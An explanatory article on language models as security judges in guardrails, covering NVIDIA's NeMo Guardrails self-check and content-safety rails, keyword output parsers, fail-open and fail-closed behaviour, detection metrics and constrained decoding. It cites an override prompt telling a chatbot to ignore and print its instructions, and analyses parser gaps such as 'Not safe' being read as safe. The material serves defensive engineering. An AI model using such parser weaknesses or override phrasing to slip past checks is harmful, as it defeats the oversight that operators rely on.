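# Fixed-label guardrails and the reliability of language models as security judges

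## Background on language models as security classifiers

A security classifier sorts text or other data into a few categories, most often "safe" and "unsafe", so that other software can act on the result. Spam filters have done this for decades. More recently, developers have given the job to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model in this role is called a judge, and it usually works inside a guardrail. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on it to reduce risk.

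The documentation for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software framework for building such checks, includes an example. ABC Company, a fictional firm introduced in *Demo Use Case*, runs a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the staff handbook. Without a check, the bot prints its instructions when a user tells it to ignore them and print them out. NVIDIA then adds a check, a separate call to a language model. The call contains the user's message, a company policy of ten rules (including bans on abusive language, code and requests for the bot's instructions) and a yes-or-no question about whether to block the message. For the same request, the model returns "Yes", and the user sees only "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." When a user asks how many vacation days they get, the model returns "No" and the question goes to the bot. NVIDIA notes that the bot then answers incorrectly, which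 the check could not have prevented because it covered only the question.

Security teams use judges to check prompts, the messages sent to a chatbot. Two kinds of hostile prompt recur in the literature. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for a small detection model, defines a jailbreak as a malicious instruction designed to override a model's safety features, and a prompt injection as the use of untrusted text from users or third parties to make a model carry out unintended instructions. A judge can also check the chatbot's replies, incoming emails for phishing, program code for vulnerabilities, and the alerts that monitoring software raises for human analysts. Emails and code can also carry prompt injections. For example, an email that is harmless to a human reader may contain an injection aimed at an AI assistant that processes the inbox.

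The label set (the list of permitted verdicts) varies with the task. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sorts prompts into safe, dual-use and unsafe, but asks the judge six separate yes-or-no questions about each reply.

### Why a free reply is a problem

Ordinary software handles the judge's reply. At ABC Company, the program needs one of two words to choose between its two branches, block and pass on. A language model can reply "Yes", but it can also reply "Answer: yes" or write a paragraph about the matter without reaching a decision. *Koa-decision* (2026) identifies this as a general obstacle to using language models as classifiers, because their output can remain free-form and many tokens long, which makes it awkward to build into a larger system.

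In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) ran eleven openly downloadable models on five text classification tasks. Some models wrapped the label in bullet points or markdown formatting, or put "Answer:" in front of it. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the rate of unusable replies fell from 0.22% for the smallest model they tested to 0.01% for the largest. These rates are low, but at 0.22%, a service that screens a million messages a day would get no usable verdict on 2,200 of them and would still have to block or pass each one.

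One of two remedies is an output parser, code that reads the finished reply and converts it to a label. Developers write prompts that make replies easier to parse. For instance, the judge prompts in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) require a short reply in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, with a field that holds "yes" or "no". *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measures success by the parse rate, the share of replies that code can read in the expected format.

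Parsers can also introduce errors. Cook and Song's parser searched for the longest label first, because "positive" also occurs inside "very positive". Likewise, "unsafe" contains "safe", so a parser that searched for "safe" first would misread an "unsafe" verdict as "safe". Some developers use a second language model as the parser. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports, from the logs of earlier experiments on a letter puzzle, that such a parser may correct an answer when it should only extract it. For example, removing stray hyphens or spaces could make a wrong answer right.

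Constrained decoding, the other remedy, works as the model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it excludes any token that would break the required format.

### Tokens, logits and greedy decoding

A language model builds its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a number for every token in that vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens produced so far. This number is the token's logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities that sum to one. For a token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ:

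$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps", with logits of 3, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these logits are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 30.2, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, here "Yes". Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and would return "No" about one time in four. Greedy decoding is attractive for security checks because the same message should get the same verdict every time. In practice, it is nearly but not perfectly consistent. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, set the randomness setting to zero and found that identical inputs could still produce different verdicts. Cook and Song name one possible cause, small differences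 in how hardware rounds its calculations.

Many labels take up more than one token. The probability of a whole label *y* with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, given an input *x*, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})$$

A label whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.72. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking and is easier to compute. The first token does not always identify the label. One of Cook and Song's tasks has the labels "very positive" and "very negative", which Gemma 4 splits into two tokens each, so both labels begin with the same token.

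### Prompted judges, guard models and fixed-output classifiers

The judge at ABC Company is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model made into a classifier by instructions alone. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents this as *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*), where *X* is the material under evaluation, *C* is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps a few examples) and *R* is the result. Changing the policy requires editing *C* but not retraining the model. *CompanionSafe* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as prompted judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that such judges can be sensitive to the wording of the prompt. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the documentation page for the ABC Company check, warns that performance depends strongly on how well the model follows the instructions, and suggests a purpose-built safety model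 where it does not follow them reliably.

Developers build guard models by training a language model further on examples that carry safety labels. Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard series on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026). A guard model still generates its verdict as text. Dong and colleagues observed that Meta's Llama Guard, an early guard model, offers no guaranteed reliability because its results depend on how well the model understands the categories and how accurately it predicts. Guard models can also resemble prompted judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that takes a policy written by the developer, and *CompanionSafe* gives it the same prompt as the general-purpose judges.

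Conventional classifiers don't generate text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a typical chatbot model has. Its last layer has two outputs, "benign" and "malicious", instead of one for each token in a vocabulary. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, the model assigns each class a probability, and the class with the higher probability becomes the verdict. Every verdict is therefore one of the two labels, so the model needs neither a parser for free text nor constrained decoding.

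A security classifier can miss most attacks. Le and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on 770 harmless messages from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 automatically generated attacks. The counts here are calculated from their published rates. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 25 attacks and wrongly flagged 37 harmless messages. The smallest Qwen3Guard caught 86 attacks with 74 false alarms, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 117 with 15 false alarms. A prompted judge built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 138 with 30 false alarms, and it now runs as a live check on those chatbots.

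This ranking may not generalize, because Le and colleagues tested their own judge on their own private data and chose harmless messages that resemble attacks. Meta recommends training Prompt Guard further on data from the application where it will be used. Cook and Song cite evidence that small models with a fixed output layer, once trained for a task, often outperform much larger prompted models.

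### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" has four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts for a judge that screened 1,000 messages, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

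Suppose a judge reads 1,000 messages, 100 of them dangerous, and flags 80 of the dangerous messages and 45 of the harmless ones. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of dangerous messages that it flags, 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dangerous, 80 of 125, or 0.64. It falls when attacks become rarer, even if the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. Many papers also report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is 0.71 here. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.935, only slightly higher than the 0.90 that a program would score by never flagging anything.

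Many classifiers give each input a score, and the program flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a true-positive rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compares two fixed-output classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, whose ranking depends on the measure used. RoBERTa had the higher macro-F1, about 0.95, but DeBERTa caught substantially more attacks when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would therefore have reason to choose DeBERTa despite its lower macro-F1.

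AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier's scores separate dangerous inputs from harmless ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. If two dangerous messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the dangerous message scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers use AUROC to compare other groups, as Cook and Song do when they test whether a model's right verdicts get higher confidence than its wrong ones.

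A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its actual accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

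Good calibration does not always come with good discrimination. When Cook and Song had models give a label and then state their confidence on a five-step verbal scale, the average ECE was 0.15 and the average AUROC was 0.64. Computing confidence from the probabilities of the label's tokens gave a worse ECE, about 0.22, but a clearly better AUROC, about 0.76. Discrimination matters most to an operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a human, while calibration matters to one who reads the confidence score as a literal chance of error.

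### Form, correctness and resistance

A verdict has valid form if the program receives a label from its list, and it is correct if the label fits the input. A judge is resistant if its verdicts stay correct when someone has written the input to get a wrong one. A judge can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a judge that returned "No" to every message at ABC Company would always give a valid label but would stop nothing. If a judge responded to an attack with "I would strongly advise against letting this through", its judgment would be correct, but the program would not receive a label.

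Published accuracy figures often depend on the format of a model's answers as well as their correctness. Cook and Song count an unreadable reply as wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if their code cannot extract it. A better parser or a stricter format can therefore raise measured accuracy without improving the model's judgement.

Correctness and resistance are also easy to confuse, because the inputs in security tests are so often attacks. Fomin (2026) separates them in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He trained a classifier to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.996 or slightly higher on new examples from the same collections as its training data, but 0.912 on collections it had never seen. Nobody had written those unseen prompts to fool this classifier, so unfamiliar text was enough to cause the drop, an effect known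 as distribution shift. Fomin treats attackers who adapt their text to a specific defence as a separate problem that needs its own tests. Judges do face such attackers, and Al Masoud and colleagues give attacks on the judge itself a separate category in their review of 45 studies.

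## How NeMo Guardrails turns a model's reply into allow or block

NVIDIA first released NeMo Guardrails in 2023 as an open-source Python library. It sits between an application and a language model and runs checks called rails. An input rail examines the user's message, and an output rail examines the model's answer before it reaches the user. A dialog rail steers the conversation by sorting messages into categories the developer has defined. As of October 2026, the current release is 0.24.1, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Release 0.24.0 changed how the library turns a check's result into a decision.

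### From the user's message to the refusal

ABC Company's check is a self-check input rail. To set it up, the developer lists "self check input" among the input rails in the configuration file and provides a prompt template with a placeholder for the user's message. If the template is missing, the library raises an error when it loads the configuration, before the chatbot takes any messages.

NVIDIA supplies two sample templates. With the short one, the model judges whether the user's instruction would make a language model break moderation policies. The long one lists ten grounds for blocking, much like the policy at ABC Company, with an instruction to treat them as strict rules. NVIDIA describes the short template as faster and the long one as more robust, but gives no measurements. It presents both as starting points that need further evaluation before production use.

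When a message arrives, the check proceeds as follows:

1. The library copies the message into the template.
2. It sends the completed prompt to a language model, in a separate call from the one that will answer the user.
3. The model generates a reply, which should be "yes" to block the message and "no" to allow it.
4. An output parser converts the reply to True or False. True means that the message may proceed, so a "yes" becomes False.
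5. If the result is False, a short script in Colang, NVIDIA's language for scripting conversations, sends the refusal and stops. If it is True, the message goes on to the next rail or to the main model.

The refusal is fixed text that the developer can replace. For some rails, a small program can also detect the language of the user's message, and the library then chooses among versions of the refusal in nine languages.

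These extra calls take time and tokens. In an example log from NVIDIA's guide to output rails, the input check took 0.35 seconds and 169 tokens, the answer 0.67 seconds and 90 tokens, and the output check 0.40 seconds and 153 tokens. Together, the checks used 322 of the 412 tokens and slightly more than half of the time. The answer was a reminder that the company's proprietary information must stay confidential. The judge allowed it by replying "No", but a simpler rail that searches for forbidden terms blocked it because it contained the word "proprietary".

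The judge can be the same model that answers the user. NVIDIA offers a default configuration that works this way on its own platform, as a lightweight check that needs no dedicated safety model. Since release 0.24.0, developers can also run several self-checks in a row, each with its own prompt and, optionally, its own model. In NVIDIA's example, GPT-5.5 answers users while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini runs two output checks, one for inappropriate content and one for leaks of internal data. The process stops at the first check that blocks. False alarms add up across checks. If two checks each wrongly block 5% of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly block 9.75% of them.

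### A request for a label

These steps don't limit what the judge can write. The template includes an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", and the parser interprets whatever the judge returns. The content-safety rails in version 0.17.0 work in much the same way. NVIDIA's published source code for them shows that the library called the model with the completed prompt, any strings at which generation should stop, a randomness setting of practically zero and a maximum length, but no list of permitted answers.

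That version limited replies to three tokens by default, though developers could change the limit. A model that started its reply with a sentence could be cut off before it gave a verdict.

Constrained decoding, which some model providers offer as "structured output", would rule out such a sentence. *Engine Feature Support*, NVIDIA's long comparison of the library's features, has no entry for passing this setting to a judge. It does list a structured response, but this is an object in which the library returns its results to the application, and it does not limit the judge's words. Developers can attach custom headers and query parameters to the requests for a particular model, but NVIDIA does not present these as a way to fix the form of a verdict. The documented self-check therefore depends on its parser.

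### The keyword parser

The library's general-purpose parser is a function named `is_content_safe`. It searches the reply for keywords. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, the reference page for the library's parsers, lists its rules in this order:

1. If the reply contains "safe", the content is safe.
2. If the reply contains "unsafe" or "yes", the content is unsafe.
3. If the reply contains "no", the content is safe.

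This list cannot be a complete account of the method, because code that checked for each keyword in this order, even inside longer words, would misread every "unsafe" as "safe". To give the documented results, the code must either match whole words or test for "unsafe" before "safe". NVIDIA's documentation does not specify which it does, or what happens when a non-empty reply matches no keyword. Both omissions affect the outcome for some of the six replies below.

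| Judge's reply | What the documentation establishes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "yes" means unsafe | Block |
| "No." | "no" means safe | Allow |
| "unsafe", followed by a category | "unsafe" means unsafe | Block |
| "Not safe" | "safe" means safe, and no rule covers negation | Not established; a literal reading gives allow |
| "I cannot tell" | No keyword appears as a whole word, but "cannot" contains the letters "no" | Not established |
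| Empty reply | The default parser treats an empty reply as unsafe | Block |

"Not safe" is the more troubling of the two open cases, because the program may allow a message that the judge has flagged as unsafe. If the judge replies "I cannot tell", a search for letters would find "no" inside "cannot" and allow the message. A search for whole words would find no match, and the outcome would depend on the undocumented default. A developer can check both cases by running the two phrases through the parser in the installed version.

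Longer replies can also cause errors because they can contain several keywords. NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, the guide to the rails that use guard models, includes a template for Google's ShieldGemma. The template requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No" and then reasons step by step, and it assigns `is_content_safe` as the parser. Suppose the model replied, "No. The user asks how locks work, and yes, a burglar might ask the same." The verdict is "no", but the reply also contains "yes", which comes earlier in the list of rules. If the parser checks the whole reply and follows that order, it will block a message that the model classified as safe. The old limit of three tokens would have cut off the explanation, but the default limit is now 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for it.

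The parser also depends on how the question is worded. In NVIDIA's templates, the question is whether to block the text or whether it is harmful, so "yes" leads to a block. A developer who changed the question to "Is this message safe?" and kept the parser would reverse the check, blocking messages the model correctly judged safe and allowing those it correctly judged unsafe. Every reply would still be in valid form, so no error would appear. NVIDIA warns developers to change the parser's logic when they change the meaning of the answers.

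NVIDIA faced the same problem in its own fact-checking rail, where "yes" is the favourable answer, so the library inverts the parser's result for that rail. The reference page is inconsistent, because it defines True as safe but its note on fact-checking describes False as the value for safe content.

### Empty replies and the token budget

A rail fails closed if it blocks a message when its check produces no usable verdict, and fails open if it allows the message. The self-check input and output rails fail closed on empty replies, as the last row of the table shows.

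Reasoning models can return empty replies even when nothing is wrong with the message they are judging. They generate a reasoning trace before the final answer, and both count towards the same token limit. If the trace uses up the limit, the model returns no visible answer and a code indicating that it stopped because of length. The library logs a warning and continues with the empty text, which the parser normally treats as unsafe. NVIDIA advises developers using a reasoning model as a judge to set a limit that covers both the trace and the verdict, and its examples use 2,048 tokens. The same advice applies to guard models that reason, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

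A user whose harmless question runs into this limit gets the same refusal as an attacker, and the difference appears only in the log. An operator who counts every refusal as a detected attack will therefore overstate how many attacks the rail has caught, and may believe hostile messages have surged when the budget is simply too small.

The fact-checking rail shows that failing closed depends on every step between the model's reply and the resulting action. The parser treats an empty reply as unsafe, but the rail inverts the parser's result, so the same default would count an empty reply as a successful fact-check. NVIDIA prevents this with a separate rule that gives an empty reply a failing score of 0.0.

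Neither policy is right for every service. If the judge's provider has an outage, a chatbot that fails closed refuses everyone until the provider recovers. A chatbot that fails open keeps answering without any checks, so an attacker gains as much from making the judge fail as from deceiving it. Release 0.24.0 leaves the choice to the developer in at least one case. It adds a rail that connects to F5 AI Guardrails, an outside scanning service, and the developer can set that rail to fail open or closed when the service returns an error.

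### Parsers for guard models

Content-safety rails send the text to a guard model instead of a general-purpose one. The library supports NVIDIA's Nemotron models, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, among others. These models use different reply formats, so the developer must name a parser with each prompt.

Some of NVIDIA's guard models reply in JSON. The "User Safety" field holds the verdict on the user's message, and another field lists the violated categories. When the model also checks an answer, the "Response Safety" field holds that verdict. The parser for this format looks up the field it needs, which is more reliable than a keyword search because the name "User Safety" contains the letters "safe" whatever the verdict is.

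Another model, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, uses different words. NVIDIA's *Content Safety with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* shows that it replies to a harmless exchange with two lines, "Prompt harm: unharmful" and "Response harm: unharmful". The parser for this model first removes any reasoning trace, then finds the relevant line and extracts the value. If it cannot extract one, it returns "harmful", so it fails closed by design. The keyword parser would not work here because "Prompt harm: unharmful" contains none of its keywords.

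A guard model's output format and the library's parser can easily fail to match, as happened with a later model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. NVIDIA built it on Google's Gemma 3, and it checks images as well as text. It returns a string that contains a label for the input, a label for the response if there is one, and optionally a list of violated categories. According to the release notes, NeMo Guardrails 0.24.1 fixed the content-safety rails so that they parse Nemotron 3.5 responses. The library needed this patch even though NVIDIA makes both the library and the model. Greater accuracy would not have removed the need for it, because the library cannot use a label it cannot parse.

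A developer who changes guard models should therefore test the parser on the new model's real replies to harmless messages as well as attacks. A parser that fails closed will block every message if it cannot read any of the model's replies, so it would appear perfect on a test set made up only of attacks.

### Explicit outcomes in version 0.24.0

Before release 0.24.0, the library had a second step after the parser, which decided whether the value returned by a rail's code meant allow or block. That code, which NVIDIA calls an action, could return almost any kind of value. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* documents the rules for actions that did not define their own. False or a number below 0.5 meant block, and the library treated any other result as allowed by default.

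That last rule failed open. If a developer's action returned the text "unsafe", the fallback would have allowed the content, because text is neither False nor a number. The 0.17.0 code for content-safety checks on answers had a similar gap, because it treated an answer as allowed if the result had no entry named "allowed".

Release 0.24.0 removed these rules. Built-in rails must now return a RailOutcome object, which contains an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text. A transforming rail passes on an altered version, for example with personal details masked. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, the library no longer infers a decision from a Boolean or a number, and code that supplies its own mapping produces an error. Custom actions can still return other values if the developer's Colang script interprets them explicitly. NVIDIA has not updated all its documentation, and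 the self-check page still gives the result as True or False.

The same release closed several other ways for a check to pass without having worked:

- The library now reports an error when it cannot parse a content-safety reply. Earlier it treated such a reply as a successful check.
- Output rails that examine an answer while it is still being generated now fail closed if the action behind them fails.
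- A program can ask the library's server to check a message without generating an answer. If the requested rails cannot run on that message, the server now returns an error, where earlier it silently returned a pass.

On an older release, a passed check does not necessarily mean the judge approved the content. Upgrading adds an explicit outcome, but this only prevents misreadings that occur after the parser. If the parser mistakes "Not safe" for "safe", the rail will still explicitly allow the content.

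### Two engines

The library can run these rails on either of two engines. LLMRails, the full version, runs Colang scripts, dialog rails and custom actions. IORails is faster but handles only input rails, output rails and checks on a model's use of outside tools. It calls each rail's action directly instead of running a Colang script. NVIDIA counts 78 ways to attach its built-in rails to a conversation, and IORails supports 59 of them.

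NVIDIA recommends an entry point that chooses the engine automatically. It selects IORails if the configuration uses only supported features, and otherwise falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason. Adding a single dialog rail therefore moves the whole configuration to LLMRails. This can affect whether an operator can tell a deliberate block from a failed check, because NVIDIA announced that separation in 0.24.0 for IORails specifically. A developer who depends on IORails can require it, and an unsupported configuration then produces an error.

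IORails can also start generating the answer while the input rails are still running, and discard it if a rail blocks the message. This shortens the wait for harmless messages. IORails turns the feature off when an input rail rewrites the message, because the model would otherwise start from the original version.

In both engines, output rails check only the final answer, not the main model's reasoning trace. One of IORails' return formats puts that trace before the answer in the same message, so an application that displays the message unchanged would show users text that no output rail has checked.

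### Dialog rails

Dialog rails sort messages by what the user wants rather than by whether they are dangerous. The developer writes sample messages and groups them under short names, which NVIDIA calls canonical forms or user intents. At ABC Company, for instance, "How many vacation days do I get?" might go under "ask about leave", and "Print your instructions" under "ask for the bot's instructions".

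The library first searches for the samples most similar to the new message. The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The library puts the closest samples into a prompt and uses a language model to identify the intent. If the developer has written a Colang script for that intent, the script determines the next step, which could be a refusal. Otherwise the model generates the next step, using the most similar scripts as examples. The library then replies to the user with a prewritten message if there is one, and otherwise has the model write the reply.

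When the developer has scripted everything for an intent, the model only chooses the intent, and the user gets the prewritten answer. But the model generates the intent's name as text, and that name may not match any script. If it doesn't, the library prompts the model to generate the next step too, rather than blocking as a self-check does when it receives an empty reply. Dialog rails alone are therefore not a reliable way for an operator to refuse unfamiliar requests.

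The `embeddings_only` setting removes the model from the first stage. The library instead uses the intent of the sample closest to the message, which saves a model call and removes the need to interpret a generated name. The intent then comes from the developer's list, much as a fixed-output classifier's verdict comes from its fixed set of labels. But some sample is always the closest, even when the message resembles none of them, so the library can wrongly assign a harmless intent to a request the developer never anticipated.

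Another setting has the model predict the intent, the next step and the reply in one call, although the developer's scripts and prewritten messages still take precedence where they apply. NVIDIA notes that using a single call reduces delay but may lower quality.

### Validation in Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI, a separate open-source framework, has a validator that accepts a label only if it is one of the choices the developer listed. If the label fails, the framework can ask the model again. With "safe" and "unsafe" as the choices, "Not safe" would fail, whereas a keyword parser might find "safe" in it and allow the message.

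Each retry adds a model call and delay, and the new reply may also be invalid, so the developer still has to decide whether to fail open or closed after the last attempt. Even a valid reply on a later attempt may be unreliable, because a model that first answered "I cannot tell" may pick one of the two labels without better grounds.

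## How constrained decoding forces an answer from a fixed list

Before the model generates each token, constrained decoding rules out any that cannot lead to a permitted answer, whereas a validator can reject a bad reply only after the model has finished it. Under this constraint, a judge that would otherwise reply "I cannot tell" has to produce "safe" or "unsafe", so the program usually doesn't need retries or a keyword search like the one in NeMo Guardrails.

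### Masking one token at a time

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, described the method behind Outlines, an open-source Python library. Constrained decoding adds a filter to the usual token-by-token generation. With a fixed list of labels, it works as follows:

1. Before any messages arrive, the software splits each label into tokens and arranges them in a prefix tree, where labels that start with the same tokens share a branch. An end-of-answer token closes each label.
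2. The model reads the prompt and computes a probability for every token.
3. The software finds its current position in the tree and looks up which tokens can come next.
4. It masks all other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
5. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to one again.
6. It chooses a token, by greedy decoding or by sampling, and moves along that branch.
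7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until it reaches an end-of-answer token.

Let *A* be the set of tokens allowed after the tokens produced so far. For an input *x*, the masked probability of the next token is then:

$$q(t_k \mid x, t_{<k}) = \frac{p(t_k \mid x, t_{<k})\,\mathbf{1}[t_k \in A]}{Z_k}, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{v \in A} p(v \mid x, t_{<k})$$

Here *p* is the model's original probability, and the bold **1** equals one for an allowed token and zero for any other. *Z* is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens.

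Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.67, "No" 0.24 and "Perhaps" 0.09, and the list allows only "Yes" and "No". *Z* is then 0.91, and the masked probabilities are about 0.74 and 0.26. "Yes" is still almost three times as likely as "No", because masking divides both by the same number. If every label is a single token, the software masks the label choice only once, so the labels keep their original ranking. A label can get a high masked probability even if the model originally gave it very little, because the division works for any *Z* above zero.

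### Regular expressions, schemas and grammars

A list of labels is the simplest constraint. A regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, can describe the same list and many other patterns. For example, `benign|malicious (script|link)` allows three labels, with the vertical bar meaning "or". Outlines converts such a pattern into a finite-state machine. The machine has a finite set of states, including a start state and one or more accepting states in which the text is complete. It reads characters from a defined alphabet, and a rule determines which state it moves to after each character.

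The machine also determines which tokens to mask. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state. A token is valid if reading its characters takes the machine from its current state to a live one:

$$V_{\text{valid}}(q) = \{\, w \in V : \delta^*(q, w) \in Q_{\text{live}} \,\}$$

In this formula, *V* is the vocabulary, *q* is the current state and δ* gives the state the machine reaches after reading all of token *w*. Willard and Louf use a pattern for decimal numbers as an example, with a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is invalid. If the model produces ".2", only "42" and "1" can come next, because a second decimal point would break the pattern.

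*SGLang* (2023), a paper on software for running language models, points out that the characters in a pattern do not correspond one to one with the tokens a model generates. A model's vocabulary might contain "malicious" as well as the fragments "mal" and "icious". A character-based machine would let the model generate the word either way, while a prefix tree built from a single way of splitting each label would allow only one.

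Checking the whole vocabulary at every step is slow, because even the early model GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Outlines checks all the tokens in advance and stores an index of the valid ones for each state. During generation it only looks up the current state, which takes about the same time on average regardless of vocabulary size. The index uses extra memory for each state.

Willard and Louf also asked a version of GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the model wrote a sentence giving the year as about 1895. With a pattern that required a four-digit year starting with 19, it answered 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928, so both answers are wrong, but a program could read the constrained one directly as a year.

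Developers more often write a JSON schema, which describes the fields of a JSON object and the values each may hold. The keyword `enum` lists the permitted values of a field. A schema for the three labels above could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["benign", "malicious script", "malicious link"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["verdict"],
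  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

According to *SGLang*, software can turn a schema like this into a regular expression and then into a finite-state machine. The schema fixes the opening brace, the field name and the punctuation, so the model has a choice only when it reaches the value. Schemas can also combine labels with free text. In an example from dottxt, a company that sells structured-output software, a customer-service ticket has an intent from a list of three, an urgency from a list of four and a written reply of up to 400 characters.

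A finite-state machine cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth, because it has a fixed number of states. A context-free grammar can describe such nesting, because its rules can refer to themselves. Programming languages need such a grammar. Software can enforce it with a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with an added stack that records which brackets or other structures are still open. In Willard and Louf's example, a model is writing the start of a Python function, `def foo():`. After "def f", the software must not treat "f" as the complete name, because the next token could be "oo(", which finishes the name and opens the bracket. A judge that returns one label doesn't need a grammar of this kind, but a judge that returns a nested report of findings might.

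### When labels have several tokens

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a permitted label, but not how likely the model is to finish that label. If labels have several tokens, this can change which label the model outputs.

In this invented example, a judge uses the three labels in the schema above. It starts its answer with "benign" with a probability of 0.30 and "malicious" with a probability of 0.40. The remaining 0.30 goes to words that don't begin any label. After "malicious", the probability is 0.05 for "script", 0.05 for "link", and 0.90 for continuations that are not on the list, such as "attachment". The example assumes that the judge always stops after completing a label.

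With step-by-step masking, the first choice is between "benign" and "malicious", which have a combined probability of 0.70. Rescaling gives "malicious" 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 57%, and "benign" about 43%. After "malicious", the software rescales "script" and "link" from 0.05 to 0.50 each. The output must now be a malicious label, even though the model gave those two endings a combined probability of only 0.10. Sampling therefore returns a malicious label about 57% of the time, while greedy decoding always returns one.

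Whole-label scoring calculates the probability of each complete label before comparing them. "Benign" has a probability of 0.30, while "malicious script" and "malicious link" each have 0.40 × 0.05, or 0.02. The total is 0.34, so "benign" gets 0.30 ÷ 0.34, or about 88%. With the same original probabilities from the judge and the same label list, the program would block the message under greedy masking and allow it under whole-label scoring.

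Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that accounts for the difference. Under step-by-step masking, the probability of a permitted label *y* is its original probability divided by the value of *Z* at every step along its path. Whole-label scoring divides every label in the list *L* by the same total:

$$q_{\text{step}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_k Z_k}, \qquad q_{\text{whole}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)}$$

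For "benign", the product of the *Z* values is 0.70. For each malicious label it is 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.07, so masking boosts those labels ten times as much as "benign". The effect nearly disappears when almost all of the model's probability is on permitted tokens, because every *Z* is then close to one.

Whole-label scoring preserves the relative probabilities that the model gave to the complete labels, but it does not guarantee the better security verdict. In the example, the model may have been about to write "malicious attachment". If so, it was more likely to call the message dangerous, and "benign" would score highest only because the list has no label for attachments. A developer who notices this could add the missing label to both the list and the prompt. Using just two single-token labels would avoid the problem, but the verdict would be less detailed.

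### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated this distortion in Mixtral, an openly downloadable model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it succeeded about 90% of the time. When they applied a grammar that allows only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1, the success rate fell to 30%.

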